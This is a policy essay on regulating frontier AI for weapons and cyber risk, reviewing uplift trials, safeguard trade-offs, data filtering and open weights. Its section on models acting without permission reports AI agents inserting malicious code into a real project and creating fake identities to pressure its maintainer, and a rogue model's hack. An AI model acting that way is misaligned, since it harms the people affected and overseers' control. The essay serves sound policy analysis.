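This test considers benefits, which Ebers found missing from the EU's AI Act, but it could be too lenient. In the earlier example, a model causes $10 billion of expected harm a year, and a $100 million safeguard would halve that harm. If the model's expected benefits are $50 billion a year, it passes the test without the safeguard. The more useful a model is, the more danger its developer may leave in place, even when removing it would be cheap. Commerce Department rules could require developers to adopt any safeguard that prevents more harm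 than it costs, but it would be safer for Congress to put that requirement in the bill.

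## How much AI adds to the danger of mass-casualty weapons

To apply the FRONTIER Act's test, a verifier has to estimate how much catastrophic risk a model creates. For weapons, the estimate depends on uplift, which is how much AI adds to what other tools offer. If an attacker could find the same information with a search engine, restricting a chatbot inconveniences scientists without stopping the attacker. But even burdensome restrictions may be worthwhile if the chatbot lets amateurs do work that once required a trained virologist.

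Researchers have tried to measure uplift with knowledge tests, planning exercises and laboratory trials. A knowledge test compares a model's answers with those of experts. It is cheap and easy to repeat, but no user takes part, so it can't show whether an amateur would ask the right questions or notice a wrong answer. In a planning exercise, some people work with AI and others with only the internet, and experts grade what they write. This measures how much AI helps a person, but a plan that looks good may fail in practice. In a laboratory trial, participants have to make something work themselves. Such trials come closest to a real attempt, but they are slow and expensive, and for safety they use substitutes for dangerous pathogens. Participants also receive equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain.

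### Two null results in early 2024

In January 2024, the US research institute RAND published one of the first planning exercises, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three played terrorists, mercenaries or members of a doomsday cult, and had seven weeks to plan a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models from summer 2023. Experts in biology and security scored the plans from 1 to 9. No plan was good enough to carry out, and plans made with AI averaged 3.30, against 3.52 without it, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64).

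The exercise was too small to show that AI makes no difference. Its published test statistic implies a 95% interval for the AI's effect of roughly a 1.2-point loss to a 0.8-point gain. The teams' own skills mattered more than the AI. An extra team of experienced chatbot users got the highest score, 5.24, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its success in biology mainly to diligent reading of scientific papers. One of the two models refused many detailed questions, so the exercise partly measured that model's safeguards.

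OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial the same month. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students each worked on five research tasks. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The biologists given GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

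Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the many comparisons it had made. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, because no correction would have been needed. Such corrections protect against false alarms, but OpenAI also points out that avoiding missed dangers is at least as important in a warning system. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither the RAND nor the OpenAI result should count as conclusive, because both designs had so many limitations.

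Dean Ball drew a firmer conclusion in an essay about a week after RAND's report. He reasoned that language models learn from the internet, so they shouldn't add much to what it already offers. He added that making a weapon also takes equipment, practice and repeated experiments. Even AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had not removed the need for experiments. Someone with the skill and facilities to use an AI model's advice probably wouldn't need it. Ball concluded that governments should control physical steps such as DNA synthesis, because rules on software would be very hard to enforce against people who already intend to break the law.

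He also complained, fairly at the time, that advocates of AI rules cited one another's claims instead of evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Senate that within two to three years AI might greatly widen the range of people capable of a large biological attack, but the company had not published the research behind this claim.

The claim about internet data was the weakest part of Ball's argument. Students still pay tutors even when a textbook contains everything they need for an exam. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) makes a similar point: online information is often contradictory, and a website can't help in real time when a procedure goes wrong. Ball's point about practical work has held up better, with some support from OpenAI's trial. Participants found dangerous information fairly easily without AI, yet biological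 terrorism remained rare, so OpenAI inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely to be the bottleneck.

### Models overtake experts on paper

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, introduced the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. Its questions cover how to carry out laboratory procedures and fix experiments that have gone wrong, but exclude explicitly hazardous material. Most questions include an image. Each offers several statements, and the test-taker must select every true statement and no false one to get the question right.

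Expert virologists with internet access but no AI averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields. The leading reasoning model of the time outscored 94% of them, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). SecureBio's related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers pathogens that experts selected for their potential use as weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model Beam scored 61% on this test. SecureBio says a score of 31% is better than the median expert's.

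These tests show that models have much of the relevant knowledge, but the tests have become less useful for comparing new models. Anthropic considered the VCT saturated in May 2025 because even its older model had scored above the experts' average. Three of Anthropic's 2026 models scored between 55% and 59%. Differences this small are weak evidence that one model is more dangerous than another.

Anthropic also ran a planning trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and described it in the model's system card, its release safety report. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group averaged 25%, the group with the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged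 42%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%. Anthropic gives a margin of 11 to 13 points for each average.

Anthropic calculated that participants using Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet group. This was just within the range the company's threat analysis had treated as acceptable, which was a multiple of 2.8 or less. The analysis had treated 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Every participant's plan still contained critical failures. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result too close to rule out danger and released the model with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as measures to make catastrophic misuse harder and to prevent theft of the model.

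That multiple is hard to convert into a measure of danger. A plan that scores 63% isn't 2.5 times as likely to work as one that scores 25%, since a single fatal mistake can make either worthless. The trial also had no room for a fivefold increase, because even perfect plans would have scored only four times the internet group's average. With so few participants, one or two unusually capable people could have changed a group's average considerably.

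Few developers had a comparable trial. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic, though it evidently leaves out OpenAI's older trial of GPT-4.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Scale AI and SecureBio, then ran a broader comparison in which they gave 57 biology novices eight sets of computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four sets for which experts' scores existed. The models often did better alone than the novices who used them, so people with more practice with AI might gain more. Participants knew whether they had AI, which could have affected how hard they tried.

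### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory experiment in which eight people followed basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign that Claude improved performance. Both groups did surprisingly well, which made Anthropic suspect that hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle than many experts believed. Later results on harder tasks suggested a different conclusion.

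Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a much larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The group recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks, participants spent four hours each weekday on tasks that resemble the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked without instruction, using a virus used in gene therapy. A random half had only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

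Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered completion of the three central tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. Because so few people succeeded, the comparison is nearly uninformative. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it.

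Other results point to a modest benefit. With AI, 69% of participants learned to keep a cell culture growing, compared with 55% without it (p = 0.059), and they did so about six days sooner. The share of participants who reached a given step was also higher with AI for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated a probability of about 86% that AI helped at all.

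The participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made errors in a task that required analysing DNA sequences, and novices would have had difficulty noticing them. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows how to handle a culture better than text does. Participants who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells.

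| Trial | Participants | AI tested | Result with AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 main teams of three | Two models from summer 2023 | 0.22 points lower out of 9, attack plans | p = 0.64 |
| OpenAI | 50 biologists, 50 students | GPT-4 | 0.88 and 0.25 points higher out of 10, research tasks | Not significant after correction |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Claude Opus 4 | 63% against 25%, acquisition plans | 13 points either way for each group |
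| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Several models, mainly from 2025 | 4.16 times as accurate, computer tasks | 2.63 to 6.87 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | 1.42 times as likely to succeed, typical laboratory task | 0.74 to 2.62 |

Models improved a great deal between the first two trials and the last three, but the setting seems to matter too. Zhang's and Hong's participants used models of roughly the same generation, but the estimated benefit was about three times as large in the computer study as in the laboratory study. The two studies measured different things, so that ratio is only a rough guide. Even so, anyone who predicted laboratory success from the computer results would probably have greatly overestimated the danger.

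Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because they tested beginners and a trained biologist might get more out of the same model. On the other hand, a real attacker would also have to obtain a working laboratory and materials and combine the separate tasks into one project, none of which the participants had to do.

### Models from 2026

Evidence on newer models comes mostly from developers and the experts they hire. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". In September it released a successor in two versions, Mythos 5.1 for vetted users and the more restricted Fable 5.1 for everyone else.

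Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical education make or obtain a known chemical or biological weapon and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new one. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model, while admitting that it's hard to be fully confident. It concludes that the model falls short of CB-2.

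Experts who worked with Mythos 5.1 rated its uplift from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Reviewers also found yields and doses that were guesses, and calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. This pattern is consistent with Active Site's results and suggests that a partly trained attacker may gain more than a complete beginner.

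Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which five biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise had no comparison group working without AI, so it couldn't confirm this, but the result suggests that AI can substitute for some specialist knowledge, at least in planning.

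In *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers agree that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2. They object that Anthropic may have relied on fewer than ten experts, and that it disclosed no independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had arranged outside reviews for some other dangers.

The null results of 2024 therefore no longer describe what models can add to planning. Active Site's finding that practical work holds novices back may well still be true, but its estimate of 1.42 applies to models more than a year old. The effect of a 2026 model could exceed the estimate's upper limit of 2.62, because such a model may make fewer errors in sequence analysis and give better help when an experiment fails.

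### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

None of the five trials dealt with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. For Opus 4, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by the British and American governments' AI institutes. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked three chemistry experts to rate the model's uplift. Two considered it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third rated it zero, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple searches. The ratings are too few and too far apart to support a general conclusion.

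Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave small amounts of support to chemical weapons efforts in some tests where the models operated a computer. This is evidence that safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure uplift because the tests didn't compare the models' help with what a person could have found elsewhere.

Public evidence on nuclear and radiological weapons is thinner still. Since February 2024 Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, to evaluate Anthropic's models. The agency shares only high-level results with the company, which doesn't publish them. AI probably gives terrorists little help with these weapons, because the main obstacle is getting the materials. Nuclear secrecy is a good reason to withhold the test questions and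 answers, but it leaves legislators without a published measurement of how much AI helps.

### From uplift to expected harm

AI could also change how many people attempt an attack. Expected harm in a year is the number of attempts (*N*) multiplied by the chance that each succeeds (*p*) and the harm from a success (*H*):

*E* = *N* × *p* × *H*

Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon. That is about 0.017%, or slightly less than one attack a year, and the median death toll was zero. If there is one serious attempt a year without AI, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing an epidemic that kills a million people, expected deaths are 1 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000, or 100 a year. The 1 in 10,000 chance and the million deaths are invented figures.

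| Assumption | Attempts per year | Chance of success per attempt | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| AI raises the success rate by 40% | 1 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 140 |
| AI doubles the number of attempts | 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 200 |
| Both | 2 | 1.4 in 10,000 | 280 |
| Both, but newcomers are a tenth as capable | 2 | 1.4 in 10,000 and 0.14 in 10,000 | 154 |

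Two fairly modest changes together nearly triple the expected harm. Of the 180 additional deaths, the higher success rate alone accounts for 40 and the extra attempt alone for 100. The other 40 arise because the newcomer also benefits from the higher success rate. The total depends heavily on who the newcomers are, and rises only to 154 if AI mainly attracts people with little ability.

The 40% increase is roughly Active Site's estimate for a typical laboratory task, and the effect on a whole attack could be quite different. If the attacker can't get the materials, better laboratory advice makes no difference. But if an attack required three such tasks and AI made each one 1.4 times as likely to succeed, independently of the others, success at all three would be about 2.7 times as likely. Uncertainty about the number of attempts is at least as important. If attempts doubled, expected deaths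 would rise to 148 even at the bottom of Active Site's interval, where AI makes each attempt less likely to succeed, and to 524 at the top.

Researchers know very little about how AI affects the number of attempts. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked efforts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WDBO. This suggests that some people seek such help from AI, but a blocked request doesn't show whether the person would have gone on to a laboratory or would have tried without AI.

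### Bans, safeguards and monitoring

The evidence doesn't support banning general-purpose models for the biological information they can provide. The measured benefit to novices in a laboratory is modest and uncertain, and the information that might help an attacker also helped the biologists protecting a crop. A ban would be easier to defend if trials showed that novices using AI could regularly complete the whole laboratory sequence.

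The case is stronger for safeguards against the most dangerous help, even without proof that AI has contributed to an attack. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* argues that it isn't acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong safeguards should be. The company acted on this reasoning when it classed ChatGPT agent, a model that can carry out tasks on a computer, as highly capable in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* acknowledges that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could provide meaningful help. In the example above, a safeguard that removed half of AI's additional harm would prevent 90 expected deaths a year. That could justify considerable inconvenience to legitimate users, which can be reduced. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that under narrower restrictions, the system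 switched biology questions to a weaker model about 85% less often.

A law that requires companies to maintain safeguards should also require outside tests and the reporting of gaps in coverage, because installed safeguards don't always work. In Zhang's trial, which used models from 2025, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Anthropic had a different kind of failure: from May 2025 until April 2026, its blocking classifiers did not cover the platforms where contractors rate its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms.

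Monitoring could provide some of the missing information about attempts. Developers could count serious attempts to get help with weapons and report the totals to a government body in a common format, which would show whether the number is rising. The totals would still leave out people who use open-weight models on their own computers. Monitoring also has a drawback for scientists, who may have good reasons to ask alarming questions and may not want a company to record them.

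Better measurement would improve all of these decisions. Active Site's trial is worth repeating with current models, and with trained biologists as well as novices, but it would need roughly 435 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 5% to 10%. Researchers could use fewer participants if they chose partial progress as the main outcome from the start. For chemical weapons, a panel of more than three experts would be an inexpensive first step. The nuclear agency could publish a broad rating, such as whether a new model is more helpful than the last one, without disclosing the questions. Legislators could require periodic reviews of safeguards, so that regulators relax them if large trials of capable models keep finding little uplift and tighten them if novices begin to succeed.

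## Whether dangerous capabilities can be regulated apart from general ones

A rule against helping people build weapons works only if someone can distinguish that help from help with ordinary science. SB 53 and the Romney framework both depend on this kind of distinction, as does any law aimed at a single danger. A rule written for one danger becomes a broad rule in practice if it can't restrict the dangerous capability without also restricting useful ones.

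A danger is separable if a regulator can reduce it substantially without restricting most useful work. The regulator might set limits on a model's training data, its answers, who may use it, or the physical supplies an attacker needs. A danger that can't be isolated at one of these points may be fairly easy to isolate at another.

### Biology in general-purpose models

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether filtering a model's training data reduces its knowledge of weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on all the data and the other without the documents that a classifier had scored as harmful CBRN content. Filtering lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, this removed a third of the model's gain over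 guessing. Scores for prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary science did not fall significantly.

This result only modestly supports the idea that dangerous capabilities can be separated from general ones, because two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing survived the filter. The unfiltered model was not far above guessing, so the experiment can't show how much a filter would remove from a frontier model. A stricter filter removes more, but Chen and colleagues found that its main side effect is worse performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to weapons.

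Chen and colleagues also had trouble defining harmful text. They tried six classifiers, and a large model that followed a written definition was the most accurate on artificial test documents. When they added this classifier to the filter as a second step, the trained model's score on hazardous questions rose slightly instead of falling. They suspect that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that harm is too nuanced to specify easily in a prompt. Legislators would have a similar problem, because a statute also has to define harmful content in words.

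Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers filtered dual-use biology out of the training text for open-weight language models. The models kept their general abilities, scored low on proxy questions about biological threats, and resisted a good deal of later tampering. In *DETER* (2026), Glarou and Jaggi went further by actively suppressing unwanted knowledge during training, using medicine as a harmless substitute for weapons. In a one-billion-parameter model, restoring the medical knowledge after suppression took more than 20 times as much additional training data as restoring it after filtering alone. Stronger suppression also made the models worse at material they were supposed to keep, although this trade-off improved in larger models.

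A developer can instead restrict which questions the model answers. This is more flexible because the developer can adjust the safeguard after release and relax it for vetted customers. But dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate safeguard will mostly block innocent ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model receives 10 million biology questions a month and that 100 of them come from people who want to make a weapon. A safeguard that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others will stop 95 dangerous questions and about 50,000 innocent ones, which is more than 500 mistaken refusals for every correct one.

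Whether that is acceptable depends on what the system does with a flagged question. If it passes the question to a weaker model, each mistake does the user little harm, but if it suspends the account, a scientist may lose a week's work. Anthropic's narrower restrictions on Fable 5 cut such switches by about 85%, which must have spared many legitimate users. The same reduction in the example's mistakes would leave 7,500 innocent questions blocked each month. But Anthropic's figure doesn't show what share of the remaining switches were mistakes. A law that requires such safeguards could also require developers to publish that share, measured on questions from working biologists.

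### Biological design tools

Other AI models learn from DNA or protein sequences and predict, for example, what a mutation will do or which protein will bind to a given target. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that chatbots might help novices, whereas some of these tools could advance the science and make deadlier attacks possible. Rules written for chatbots may therefore do little about the risks from these tools.

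Compute thresholds miss nearly all of these tools. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists 1,196 AI models in biology released since September 2024, including some frontier language models. The largest reported training runs for models built only for biology used about 10^24 operations, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the one in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. Lowering the thresholds to 10^24 would cover many ordinary chatbots and still miss most of the biology tools. Compute is also the wrong measure, because Epoch AI finds that progress in this field depends more on data than on computing power.

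Only 3.2% of the models in the database have any documented safeguard, and frontier language models account for more than half of those. Many of the models without one probably don't need it. A sensible rule would have to target a tool that predicts how easily a virus spreads but not one that designs small drug molecules.

The developers of Evo 2 tried to separate dangerous capabilities from general ones by filtering the training data. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (*Nature*, 2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs from all domains of life. The training data excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses. ScienceBlog reports that the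 model did no better than chance on some tasks involving eukaryotic viruses. Useful work on bacteria was still possible. Sixteen AI-designed genomes, about 5.6% of the designs, replicated and suppressed the bacteria they were meant to attack.

Voluntarily excluding viral data from general biological models mainly hinders people who study human viruses. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* says that technical and biosafety problems have limited the use of such models in virology, and introduces LucaVirus, a model made for viruses. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to want a model like this, but its existence also shows the limit of voluntary exclusion, since one team's decision doesn't bind others.

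*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurement of how selective a data filter can be. The group, which includes researchers from Britain's AI Security Institute, trained the protein model ESM-2 at five sizes, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Larger models usually predict the effects of mutations better. When viral proteins were filtered out, the models got only 36% of this improvement from size on viral proteins, but 99% of it on all others.

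The filter worked unevenly, however. In the largest model, one viral family, the retroviruses, accounted for most of the measured loss in performance, and some other families showed almost none. Someone who has the model's weights and the missing data can also restore the lost performance at modest cost, so Maiwald and colleagues conclude that governments may also need to control access to the models or to the data. Their results give some support to data controls, because the models became good at a viral family mainly by learning from that family, and data on other viruses was a poor substitute. Maiwald and colleagues caution that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, which is only a proxy for the ability to cause harm.

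Access controls would work like the customer checks proposed for chatbots. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) sorts tools by risk and sets out how to judge and verify whether a user is legitimate. These checks are less effective if an outsider can rebuild the tool from its published description. In *ReproBAIT* (2026), researchers from AISI and SecureBio asked AI coding agents to rebuild tools from limited design details, without internet access. The agents reproduced selected functions well, but none clearly reproduced the most complex tools. Restricting access therefore still protects those tools, though probably for less time as coding agents improve.

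Testing a biological tool on its own may also understate the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a general-purpose agent using such a tool may have abilities that testing either one separately would miss. A rule on biological tools can therefore supplement duties on frontier developers but can't replace them.

### The same skill attacks and defends

In cybersecurity, dangerous and useful requests are often identical. A hospital that wants to repair its network asks a model to find a flaw, confirm that an intruder could exploit it, and write a fix. An attacker needs the first two steps. Filtering the training data so that a model never learned to find flaws would prevent it from helping either of them.

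AISI's tests show how quickly models have improved at hacking. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI, describes two kinds of exercise. In the simpler one, a model must break into a target and retrieve a hidden string of text. No model could complete the expert-level versions before April 2025, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. The other exercise simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

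OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish one of these simulations, and AISI called it one of the strongest it had tested. In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that it also solved a second simulation in three of ten attempts. The original version had failed the second simulation a month earlier. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster estimate.

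The simulations are easier than real attacks because they have no defenders, few security tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-protected network, but it does conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. AISI's engineers have also used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform, which is the same kind of work done with permission.

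The two uses differ in whether the user has permission, which a model can't easily verify. But a developer can check who the customer is and choose who gets a new model first. Early access would give hospitals and water systems the preparation time Frazier wants them to have. A rule on cyberattacks therefore has to rely on controlling who gets access and when.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government adopted a voluntary version of this approach in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials, decides which models reach the threshold and count as "covered frontier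 models".

Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". They can also help officials choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

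Earlier sections of the order address defence directly by setting up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and by requiring the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack.

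The 30-day access period was a compromise. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. The 30 days cover only the government's access. The order sets no minimum time between release to trusted partners and release to the public, although that interval probably matters more to a hospital with old software.

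The order is triggered by a measured ability, so it avoids both the crudeness of a compute threshold and the difficulty of defining harmful content. A commentary in Fortune (2026) objects that regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet, and recommends continuous evaluation in real use instead. The objection is right about models that score below the NSA's threshold, which may still be dangerous. Mythos Preview failed one AISI simulation in April, and a newer version solved it in May. AISI also expects scores to keep rising if models can use more computing power during a test. But a model that can take over a simulated network clearly deserves precautions, even if nobody has foreseen all its uses.

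A developer can't work out whether a model is covered, because the benchmarks are classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It adds that the order has no public criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can judge whether the government chose them fairly.

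The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, with agencies making the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. But they depend on the Defense Department, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at resisting government pressure. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function those partners perform. This would cost little, reveal no secrets, and make it harder for officials to reward a favoured company with early access to a valuable product.

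The administration finished the voluntary framework in early August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the official who confirmed this gave no details. The government had already used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market, ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* describes the result as the start of licensing for AI releases. A voluntary scheme gives companies little certainty if officials can use powers like export controls whenever they dislike the outcome.

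### Models that act without permission

Some dangers arise without a malicious user. In July 2026 a rogue OpenAI model carried out a hack that press reports called an "unprecedented" cyber incident. A House bill unveiled after the hack would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*).

At about the same time, agents built on models from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during AISI's routine cyber tests. They also created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, according to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. In September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than the company's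 earlier models.

This danger can't be filtered out by subject matter, because writing code, opening accounts and persuading a colleague to accept a change are things customers pay agents to do. They became an attack because nobody had authorised them. An agent with access to a company's accounts could do comparable damage by moving money without being told to, and a rule about weapons or hacking might never apply. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how AI systems could deceive or sabotage people, but haven't tested the idea.

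Defining danger by the damage it does is also unreliable. LawAI considers whether an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, would have to be reported under the EU AI Act. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and nothing physical broke, so there might be no duty to report. The European Commission has recognised the mismatch in its guidelines for general-purpose models. A definition that covered any significant unauthorised action, whatever the damage, would fit such incidents better.

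The useful precautions are general rather than specific to a field. Whoever runs an agent can limit which systems it can reach, record what it does, and stop it quickly. The developer can test for unauthorised behaviour and tell the government when it occurs. These duties therefore belong in a law on frontier developers, perhaps one that applies based on characteristics of the company, and in rules for businesses that give agents access to important systems.

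### Once the weights are public

Most of these boundaries disappear when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can no longer check who uses the model or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the risk from open-weight models with dangerous capabilities as persistent and irreversible.

In the summer of 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from the previous November on the longer network simulations. AISI also estimates that open-weight models cost less to run, with a full simulation costing about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with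 $85 with the comparable Claude models.

AISI warns that this lag may not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large advances. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model then about to become open-weight. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. If capabilities double every 4.7 months, a lag of four to seven months puts the frontier ahead by a factor of roughly two to three. That lead is substantial, but four to seven months may not be enough time for a water company to replace its software.

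Before a model is released, a national government can require domestic developers to test it and filter its training data, and can forbid them to publish the weights if it is too dangerous. After release, the government can still regulate companies that host the model or build products on it, and prosecute people who commit crimes with it. But it can't recall copies of the weights, and it has little influence over foreign developers that publish new ones.

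A blanket ban on open weights would therefore have serious drawbacks and limited benefits. AISI lists advantages of open models including private hosting, low running costs, a stable model that no provider can change, and safety research that requires access to the weights. Domestic businesses and scientists would lose these advantages under a ban, while criminals could keep using foreign models. In July 2026 Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed blanket bans and urged regulators to focus on specific risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

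It makes more sense to restrict the release of weights only when a domestic model is much more dangerous than anything already public. Keeping those weights private preserves the domestic lead and gives defenders time. Once a foreign open-weight model can do the same things, the restriction no longer protects anyone and should end. The regulator would have to compare each model with the best public one, perhaps twice a year, instead of applying a fixed compute threshold.

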